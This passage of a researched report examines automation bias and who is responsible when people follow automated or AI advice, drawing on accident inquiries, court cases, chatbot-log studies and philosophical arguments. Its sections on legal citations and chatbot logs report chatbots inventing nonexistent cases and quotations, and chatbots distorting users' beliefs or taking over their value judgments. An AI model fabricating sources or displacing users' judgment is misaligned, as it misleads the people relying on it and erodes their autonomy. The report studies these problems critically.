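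On the evening of the grounding, the chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. An object appeared on the radar at about the right time and place, which seemed to confirm the GPS position. He could not see it because of the glare of the setting sun, but he assumed it was the buoy because the GPS showed the ship on course. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

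Most of these were omission errors, and most resemble weak automation bias, because the officers did not look at the evidence. The second officer's case is closer to strong bias, because the lookouts told him about the lights and he still followed the display. But he had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and may not have realised what the lights were. Investigators could not establish how he interpreted the lookouts' reports.

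The NTSB listed overreliance on automation among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act. The officers had some reason to trust the navigation system, which had been accurate for about three years. The investigation is good evidence that a crew can keep relying on automation despite a long series of warnings. It cannot show how often that happens, because it does not cover other crews that relied on GPS just as heavily and arrived safely, or that noticed a similar fault in time.

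### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. They had much less time to notice a mistake than the Royal Majesty's officers, who had hours. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, one aircraft had been classified as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

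The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the British case. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, and no answer came. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The two figures may refer to different stages of the decision, but the British inquiry had access to witness statements from both countries.

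The crew had little evidence against the system's classification. They had not received the codes for a second type of query, and much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see what other aircraft were in the wider area. Waiting would have given them the best evidence, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had really been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

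The crew over-relied on the system in the strict sense, but they probably did not show automation bias, because they had little evidence that it was wrong. The decision was also partly value-laden, since someone had to decide how much risk a crew should accept to avoid killing friendly pilots. The rules of engagement had largely settled that in advance. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a US military news story from 2004, reports that American investigators found the crew had followed those rules.

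Training had encouraged Patriot operators to rely on the system. The Defense Science Board found that its operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

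Trust in the system was reasonable when the target was a missile. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and succeeded against at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. An operator who knew only that the system rarely misclassified aircraft would have trusted those warnings too much.

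The public record of these shootings is incomplete. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the board writes that there is often too little data to identify the exact causes. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. Investigators can also explain the same event differently. US officials blamed the Tornado's misidentification on the aircraft's faulty equipment, while the British board listed eight contributing factors, including Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles.

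### Invented legal citations

Lawyers who ask a chatbot for precedents sometimes receive the name and date of a case that never existed, and even quotations from it. Whether a case exists is a well-defined question, which a lawyer with access to a legal database can usually answer in a minute or two. A lawyer who files an invented citation has therefore over-relied on the chatbot in the strict sense, even though the surrounding argument may be a matter of interpretation.

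The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with false material generated by chatbots. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025, and courts have continued to report new ones. The total can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot or how many invented citations they removed before filing.

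In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in a federal court in California, one law firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to another firm, which worked it into a brief. Neither firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute for the court, wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the citations until he tried to look them up. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

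In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case from the same year, a Georgia trial court issued an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The state's Court of Appeals threw it out and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that generative AI had produced the false citations but did not establish this.

These cases complicate the theory that people reject wrong advice when it is easy to check. The advice was easy to check here, but that helps only if someone thinks checking is worthwhile. A lawyer may believe that the chance of an invented case is tiny, or that a colleague has already checked. A judge may assume that lawyers would not dare to cite a case they had not read.

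Errors that are easy to expose are also overrepresented in the record. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up a citation, and a search that finds nothing is hard to dispute. If a chatbot recommends a weak interpretation of a real case, or persuades a lawyer that a client does not deserve much sympathy, no database search will reveal it. If the cases in Wilner's dispute had been real but not very relevant, he might have accepted the argument, and any objection would have been a difference of opinion. The many invented citations therefore do not show that lawyers rely on chatbots more for facts than for judgment.

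### What people hand over to chatbots

Chatbot logs can record value-laden decisions that never reach a court or an investigator. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality and for those in which the user handed over value judgments or value-laden actions. A user hands over an action, for example, by asking Claude for the exact words of a message to a partner and sending them unchanged.

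To protect users' privacy, language models rated the conversations for each kind of "disempowerment potential" as none, mild, moderate or severe. Someone who often asks the chatbot who is right or wrong would count as moderate, and someone who trusts no moral guidance but the chatbot's would count as severe. On a test set, more than 95% of model ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

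Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Share of conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
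| Software development | Under 1% |

The figures show where people hand over value-laden decisions, but not how readily they accept advice on different subjects. They are at least eight times as high for personal matters as for technical ones, partly because of how the categories are defined. Two of the three categories cover only value judgments and value-laden actions, and the instructions place help with technical tasks at the lowest level for actions. A programmer who copies a chatbot's code without reading it would usually not count, however bad the code is.

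A conversation can also have the potential for harm without causing any. A user who asks whether to leave an abusive partner and follows the answer may have received good advice. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages drafted by the chatbot to partners or relatives and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me".

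The researchers found no such signs for value judgments, but their method could hardly have detected them, because a user would have had to recognise the problem and say so in the same conversation. If someone accepts a chatbot's verdict that a friend is selfish and never questions it, the conversation will contain no such sign.

User ratings do not fill this gap. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the ones with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations with signs of distorted actions received a below-average share, presumably because the users regretted what they had done. Conversations with signs of distorted beliefs were still rated above average, so people can be satisfied with a conversation that has misled them.

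In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the subjects where it was already most common. Users may have started to hand over more decisions, different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The logs cover single conversations with one company's chatbot, so they cannot show whether a user also asked a friend or later ignored the advice.

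### The values in chatbots' advice

When many people take moral advice from the same few systems, the range of values in that advice matters even if each answer is reasonable. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten language models with users of a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They sorted the reasons that people and models gave about 1,618 of these dilemmas into 60 values, such as honesty and care.

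The ten values that the models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions of values, compared with 35.2% for the ten that people mentioned most. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists, but these shared values made up a much larger share of the models' mentions. This was especially true of autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Part of this gap is to be expected, because thousands of people with different lives will mention a wider range of values than ten models. One friend giving advice might have a range as narrow as a chatbot's, but a friend advises only a few people. If millions of users get advice that stresses autonomy, many of them might give less weight to concerns such as child welfare or inclusivity, which the models mentioned less than people did.

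The models also matched people's verdicts least closely on the most divisive dilemmas. On these, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by an average of 34 percentage points. If people were split 50–50, a gap of that size would mean that the model called the behaviour acceptable 84% or 16% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Reddit users are not typical of everyone, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems or to people in general.

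*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and advice for men and women. Asked to choose between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town, three models consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others. GPT-4o, one of the three, had also labelled the value each option represented, though human reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of its labels.

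Models differ in how often they give users a verdict. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 simulated questions about minor conflicts, such as a quarrel over wearing a dirty T-shirt to a child's birthday party. None refused to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its answers, while the other three more often discussed the situation without saying who was wrong.

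### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have some control over these differences, and two of them publish guidance on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It mostly explains its reasons and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters.

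OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes guidance organised around five values, including human agency. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent: models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. These aims can conflict. If someone asks, "Was I wrong?", a direct verdict follows the instruction, but helping the person work out an answer may do more for their agency. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

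Both documents state what the companies want but provide no evidence of what happens to users. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that took place before either document was published, so their results cannot show whether the guidance works.

Their study does include an experiment in which a broad aim failed to produce a specific behaviour. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a system that scores possible replies. Sharma's group wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing replies this way hardly changed how often they took over the user's judgment. The preference model sometimes scored such a reply above one that left the judgment to the user.

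Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so researchers with access to newer conversations could repeat the analysis to see whether chatbots now give fewer verdicts. They would need to compare similar users and subjects, since a change in who uses the chatbot could also reduce the number of verdicts. They would also need to follow users after the conversation ends, because a chatbot can withhold its verdict and still leave someone with a view they would not have reached alone.

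## Arguments about moral responsibility when a person follows a system

A person who follows a system's advice may be responsible for the result, feel responsible for it, or be blamed for it, but these do not always go together. Being morally responsible means that others can fairly expect the person to answer for the decision. The courts that fined lawyers for citing invented cases blamed people who were responsible, since the lawyers could easily have checked. An accident inquiry might blame an operator who had no realistic chance of noticing a fault. A doctor who thinks "the computer decided" may not feel responsible for a choice that was hers to make.

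### The moral buffer

Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from what they do. The argument begins with physical and emotional distance. Someone who launches a missile from 1,000 miles away sees symbols on a screen and not the people it will kill. Cummings cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers have often refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost never from far away. She also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they thought were electric shocks. By her figures, 70% refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when the victim was out of sight. (In the version that produced the 70%, participants also had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate.)

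People then start to treat the system as an agent. Pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about cockpit automation. People are most likely to see a system this way when it acts on its own and gives them little feedback. If it also has a good record, they may accept it as a legitimate authority. People tend to make less effort in groups than alone, and Cummings suggests that a computer can become another member of the group. Its users can then pass some of their responsibility to it, and may deliberate less carefully as a result.

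Cummings's main civilian example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a seriously ill patient would be futile. Its designers intended it only for consultation. Cummings worries that overworked staff who have seen it predict well will treat its estimate as the decision, and tell themselves that the computer turned off the life support. She also describes a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, which she thinks could make it easier to plan people's deaths with detachment.

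The evidence supports some of these steps better than the whole argument. Milgram's participants were obeying a person, and bomber crews were killing from a distance long before software advised them, so neither finding shows that a system's recommendation makes people feel less responsible. Cummings also cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to justify their performance on a simulated flight made fewer omission and commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues add that this worked only when people had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. The experiment shows that accountability can reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't show that relying on a system weakens accountability, which Cummings's argument also depends on.

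Cummings applies the argument to any system that can harm people, whether or not the decision has a measurable answer, but its steps do not apply equally to every decision. A judge usually has the defendant in front of her, so a risk score adds little distance, though she may still treat it as an authority. The computer's contribution also matters. The Patriot system itself made the error when it classified a British Tornado as a missile. APACHE supplies only a forecast, and someone still has to decide whether a small chance of survival justifies more treatment. A doctor who says that the computer made this decision is presenting a value judgment as a measurement. Moral buffers may be no more common in value-laden decisions, but there they can also hide that someone made a value judgment.

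Even a strong buffer would only make the doctor feel less responsible. She would still be just as responsible, and the patient's family could still blame her.

### A duty to exercise judgment

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgment. In their view, someone who never looks at the evidence against a system's advice (weak automation bias) is negligent. Someone who looks at it and defers anyway (strong automation bias) fails differently, because they cannot properly justify the decision. Such a person might say that the system had usually been right before, even though the evidence suggested a mistake this time. That is a reason to trust the system in general, but the person affected deserves a reason that concerns their own case.

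The argument comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Some philosophers object to these weapons because a machine cannot appreciate the worth of the lives it takes, so letting it decide whom to kill disregards human dignity. Keeping a person in control meets this objection only if that person exercises moral judgment rather than approving whatever the machine proposes. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that an error caused by such deference is more troubling than the same error by a machine openly given the power to decide. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since the victim suffers the same harm and even a deferential overseer may catch some mistakes. The claim is more convincing as a criticism of institutions that promise human judgment but do not provide it.

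The duty does not require people to override the system. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is far better than people at a task and people cannot check its work, or cannot do so in a reasonable time. Someone may also follow advice after weighing the evidence against it, as long as they treat the advice as open to challenge and make the decision their own.

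In one example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a radiologist's system classifies a lung nodule as benign, but the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked heavily. The radiologist believes the nodule is probably not benign, yet discharges the patient without follow-up because the system seems more authoritative. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this also undermines the radiologist's autonomy, because the action contradicts the radiologist's own belief. They concede that it may not do so if the radiologist was unsure and sincerely thought the system was more reliable.

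Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is right about 99% of such nodules and the radiologist about 90%, that their errors are independent, and that half of the nodules are benign. If the system classifies a nodule as benign and the radiologist disagrees, then:

chance that it is benign = (0.99 × 0.10) ÷ (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.92

The system's record is therefore evidence about this patient, and trusting the system is less distinct from having a reason that concerns the case than the argument requires. The radiologist should probably believe the system. But there is still an 8% chance that the nodule is not benign, which may be far too high to send the patient home without another scan. The system's accuracy does not determine how much risk is acceptable, so the radiologist still has to judge that after deferring to the system on the facts.

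Nobody can calculate how often a decision-support system is right about sentencing, because informed people disagree about which sentences are right. The excuse that the system is usually right is therefore much weaker in value-laden decisions than in well-defined ones, and the duty to exercise judgment is correspondingly stronger.

### Bearing the moral weight

In a related argument, Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* holds that judges and doctors owe the people they decide about both a correct answer and what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. In a high-stakes case, showing this respect requires someone to endorse the decision as right for this particular person, while understanding what it will do to their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A machine cannot do it, so a decision left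 to an AI system would lack this respect even if the system always reached the same conclusions as human experts.

Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular defendant must face the question of whether the law is good. If judges and citizens stop making these decisions, they may lose the habit of asking such questions and the sense that they are responsible for their society.

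Part of the argument is that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him. Susienka overstates this by writing that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If 30% of similar defendants are arrested again, a judge has some reason to worry about this one, and human judges also generalise from earlier defendants. A better argument is that a forecast is only one consideration, and someone should ask whether anything about this defendant makes it misleading or less important.

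Susienka's argument is mainly about decisions that people hand over to AI, but it also has consequences for decision-support systems. A judge who reads a risk score, considers the defendant's circumstances and explains her sentence has borne the moral weight, even if she ends up exactly where the system recommended. A judge who merely announces the system's recommendation has not borne it, and neither has one who ignores the system and sentences carelessly. A judge's weight of advice, even at 0 or 1, therefore does not show whether she has respected the defendant or failed him.

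Susienka doubts that leaving a person free to override the system is enough, because psychological and institutional pressure will make overrides rare. That is plausible for the prison officials in Catalonia, who accept nearly all of their system's assessments. But judges in Virginia rejected more than half of the recommendations for leniency. The pressure seems to depend heavily on working conditions, which a court can change.

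These arguments apply differently to a compass heading. The officers of the Royal Majesty were responsible for everyone aboard, so they had a strong duty to pay attention when the evidence contradicted their display. When nothing contradicts it, the instrument's reliability is a good reason to steer by it. A heading is not a judgment about anyone, and officers do not wrong passengers, who want to arrive safely, by setting it without moral reflection. A defendant wants a fair sentence, but he may also reasonably want someone to have considered his life before imposing it. A sick passenger has a similar claim if the captain has to decide whether to turn back for him.

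The duty to look at contrary evidence depends mostly on the stakes, and can be as strong on a ship's bridge as in a courtroom. The claim to recognition depends on whether the decision is about a particular person. A cancer diagnosis is a question of fact, but on Susienka's view a patient is still entitled to a doctor who takes responsibility for what follows from it. These obligations therefore don't quite follow the distinction between well-defined and value-laden decisions.

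### The case for handing over tragic choices

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes an outcome for which nobody can properly answer. Most philosophers who write about such gaps want to close them or deny that they exist. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that they are worth having for some decisions.

Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and a person who fulfils one is still bound by the other, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday drops the belief completely. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he still feels some regret about New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble the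 second case. The comparison also fits the two kinds of decision well, because a fact can completely settle a well-defined question, while a value-laden one may leave regret even after a good decision.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by pretending the choices are not tragic, passing them to someone else, or making them and living with the guilt. Passing them on often moves the suffering to the other person. Social media companies, for instance, employ moderators to look at disturbing posts so that users do not have to, and many moderators find the work traumatic. A machine does not suffer, so delegating a tragic choice to one could spare everybody. But people get this relief only if they accept that the choice was not theirs and that nobody deserves blame for how it turned out.

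Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account. He also accepts that people who delegate too much may lose their ability to make moral decisions.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not remove responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a good way to settle a conflict can be blameless even if the outcome is painful. Two farmers who dispute a field may do best to let an arbitrator divide it, and they are then not to blame for the division. He adds that people should not be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice, so the managers would not be to blame even if they had divided the budget themselves.

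Another objection is that companies could use machines to disguise their own responsibility, which some philosophers call agency laundering. Their example is Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its algorithms when its system let advertisers target antisemitic users. Danaher answers that institutions should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. Insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm even when no one is at fault.

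Danaher and Susienka agree that these decisions weigh on the people who make them, but Danaher treats this mainly as a drawback, while Susienka treats it as part of what the decision-maker owes. Danaher's view is more persuasive when two patients have equal claims to one ventilator. A doctor's guilt doesn't help the patient who goes without, and blaming the doctor would be unjust. The hospital could adopt an allocation rule after public discussion, and a doctor who agrees with the rule could explain its result to the family in person. That would give the family much of the recognition Susienka wants, without requiring the doctor to choose between the patients.

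Danaher suggests that opaque systems may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because they do not force people to confront exactly how they trade one value against another. This argument is harder to apply to sentencing, because the state is deliberately punishing someone and should be able to tell him why. A defendant could hardly challenge a sentence from an opaque system. The comparison with the arbitrator also fails here, because the farmer who loses can ask an arbitrator to justify how he divided the field, but has nobody to ask if a machine divided it.

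The argument is also difficult to apply to decision-support systems because Danaher is writing about machines that make the decision themselves. A doctor who has to sign off a recommendation remains responsible for it. She may also end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she barely controls. Danaher warns against this kind of scapegoating. To relieve the doctor properly, the hospital would have to say openly that the choice was not hers. If it tells her she is in charge while encouraging her to feel that the computer decided, it has only given her a moral buffer.

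### When people can realistically stay in control

A duty to exercise judgment is fair only if people can fulfil it. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues argued that expecting them to do so is often unrealistic when a system is reliable but not perfect. Both experts and novices who supervise such a system tend to stop checking it, partly because even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Supervisors may also be unable to follow what the system is doing, as in high-speed financial trading, and they lose the skills they would need to take over.

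Zerilli and colleagues conclude that training cannot remove this tendency toward complacency, but that institutions can work around it. They can wait to use a system until it is clearly better than a human expert, when complacency does little harm. They can give the system and the person separate parts of a task, which keeps the person occupied with meaningful work. Or, with great caution, they can use a system that is weak enough to keep people alert but still provides information they lack. The most dangerous system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes enough errors to cause harm.

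Waiting to rely on a system until it outperforms people makes sense for reading scans, but much less for sentencing, where there is no agreed measure of better performance. Dividing the task looks more promising for value-laden decisions. A system could forecast whether a defendant will miss court, and the judge could decide how much risk justifies jail. But this separation is hard to maintain. In Green and Chen's experiment with simulated bail and loan decisions, seeing a risk score also changed how participants weighed risk, which was supposed to be left to them.

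If a hospital or court gives someone a supervisory job that no human could do well, it bears much of the responsibility for the errors that the person misses.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in criminal proceedings or to screen job candidates, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This tendency, automation bias, is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

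The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will explain how to comply.

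Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 for placing the legal duty on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. Automation bias also depends on workload, training and time pressure, which the organisation using the system controls. Another article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers and support them, but does not mention automation bias. They argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that both the provider and the organisation using the system have to act.

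They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty by just adding a warning to the manual. That would leave overseers to guard against a tendency they may not notice in themselves. Warnings sometimes help, as in Kupfer's experiment on selecting job candidates, but Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias. Such measures could go too far and lead overseers to reject good advice, harming the people it would have helped.

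Enforcement will be difficult in either case. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, so regulators would probably have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records. Regulators would also need to know what the right decision was, and Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example to show why that can be unclear. Suppose a provider treats its system as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. But an overseer who approves the list has not necessarily broken the law, because EU courts judge discrimination more by context than by fixed ratios.

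Court decisions have no outside standard of correctness, since only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can establish that a ruling was wrong. Time stamps could still show that a judge approved a recommended sentence within seconds of opening the file, which would be good evidence that she had not used her own judgment.

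## Studies that measure whether responsibility shifts

People punish someone less for a selfish choice if an AI system advised it, but advice from a person has the same effect. This result comes from one of the few experiments to measure whether taking advice shifts responsibility. Other researchers have measured how much a person contributes to a decision, how much they think they contribute, or how others reward someone who delegated it. Most of these researchers studied only one kind of decision.

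### A person's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to an outcome. It starts from how uncertain an observer would be about the person's action, and asks how much of that uncertainty remains once the observer knows the system's output:

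responsibility = H(action, given the system's output) ÷ H(action)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice whose result is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a factory inspector rejects half of all items, so the entropy of her action is 1 bit, and a system flags half of them as defective. If she always does what the system indicates, its output settles her action and her responsibility is 0. If her decisions have no connection with its output, her responsibility is 1, or 100%. If she follows it 90% of the time, whichever output it gives, the remaining uncertainty is:

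−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her responsibility is then 47%, although she departs from the system's output only once in ten items.

The measure counts only what the person adds beyond the system, so it can give a low score to someone who ignored the system. If the inspector and the system each classified 90% of items correctly and made errors independently, they would agree on 82% of items. Her score would be 68% even if she had never looked at the system's output. Counting agreement with a risk score as reliance causes a similar problem.

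Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items were longer on average. A system also showed a red or green signal for each item. Half of the students had an easy task and half had a hard one, in which the lengths of good and defective items overlapped more. Every student worked with a weaker system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a stronger one, which classified 87% correctly. The best share in the table is the responsibility of someone who combined the rectangle's length and the signal perfectly.

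| Student's task | System | Best share | Actual share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

Students' sense of their own contribution rose and fell with their actual share, but it depended even more on how good they thought the system was. Students with the hard task and the stronger system kept far too much of the decision for themselves, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the signal. Taking more responsibility in this sense can therefore be a form of under-reliance.

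In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One had a much lower threshold for flagging items, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones. Students kept an 85% share of the decision with this system, compared with 43% with the other, and felt that they contributed more. They were largely right to keep more of the decision, because the system was set to avoid missed defects much more strongly than the students' payments warranted. Even in a well-defined task, people may take back part of a decision when the system is set for priorities that differ from theirs.

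These results don't show that the students felt less morally responsible, because the questions about their own role were about contribution, such as whether they could have done as well without the system. A separate question was whether a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with the hard task and the stronger system rated this 4.3 out of 7 on average, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people can think someone contributed little to a decision and is still responsible for it.

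### Blame for delegating to a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating a task that affects someone else. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that performed as well as the participants in the room. The researchers drew one of the ten answers at random and paid the bonus only if it was correct.

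The people whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They set an amount in advance for each possible choice and outcome. On average, they rewarded the decision-maker even after a failure, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward.

| Choice | Reward after success | Reward after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Used own answers instead of a person's | 20.3 | 7.3 |
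| Delegated to a person | 20.9 | 8.3 |
| Used own answers instead of an algorithm's | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| Delegated to an algorithm | 27.0 | 13.0 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 4.4 units more than those who had used their own answers, a significant difference. Those who had delegated to a person received 1.0 unit more, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

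The evidence for this is weak, because the study tested each group separately and did not test whether the algorithm's advantage was larger than the person's. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Participants also gave 3.2 units more for delegating to the algorithm after a success, though the difference was not significant. They may have approved of using the algorithm whether or not it worked.

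Participants did not seem to delegate in order to shift blame. They delegated to the algorithm in 56% of cases and to a person in 46%, which is not a significant difference. Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate. The puzzles had correct answers, and the moral element was the effect on another person's pay, so the experiment concerns blame for a well-defined task.

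### Blame for following selfish advice

Someone who takes advice about a task still makes the decision, unlike someone who delegates it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied advice about a choice between values. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Before choosing, some read advice, written by GPT-4 or a person, that recommended the selfish or the generous option.

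The main participants were 633 Americans who judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. The judges knew who had written the advice and what it recommended, but did not read it.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
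| Selfish advice from AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a human. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point between AI and human advice, so it is better evidence than the delegation study. Judges may have been lenient partly because they approved of following advice, since they also punished generous decision-makers slightly more if they had ignored selfish advice.

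The judges also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for AI, a statistically significant but small difference. It is more surprising that the judges assigned, on average, over a third of the responsibility to a language model, although the scale may have encouraged this. They could not blame the model's developer, and judges who held only the decision-maker responsible had to choose 0, the end of the scale.

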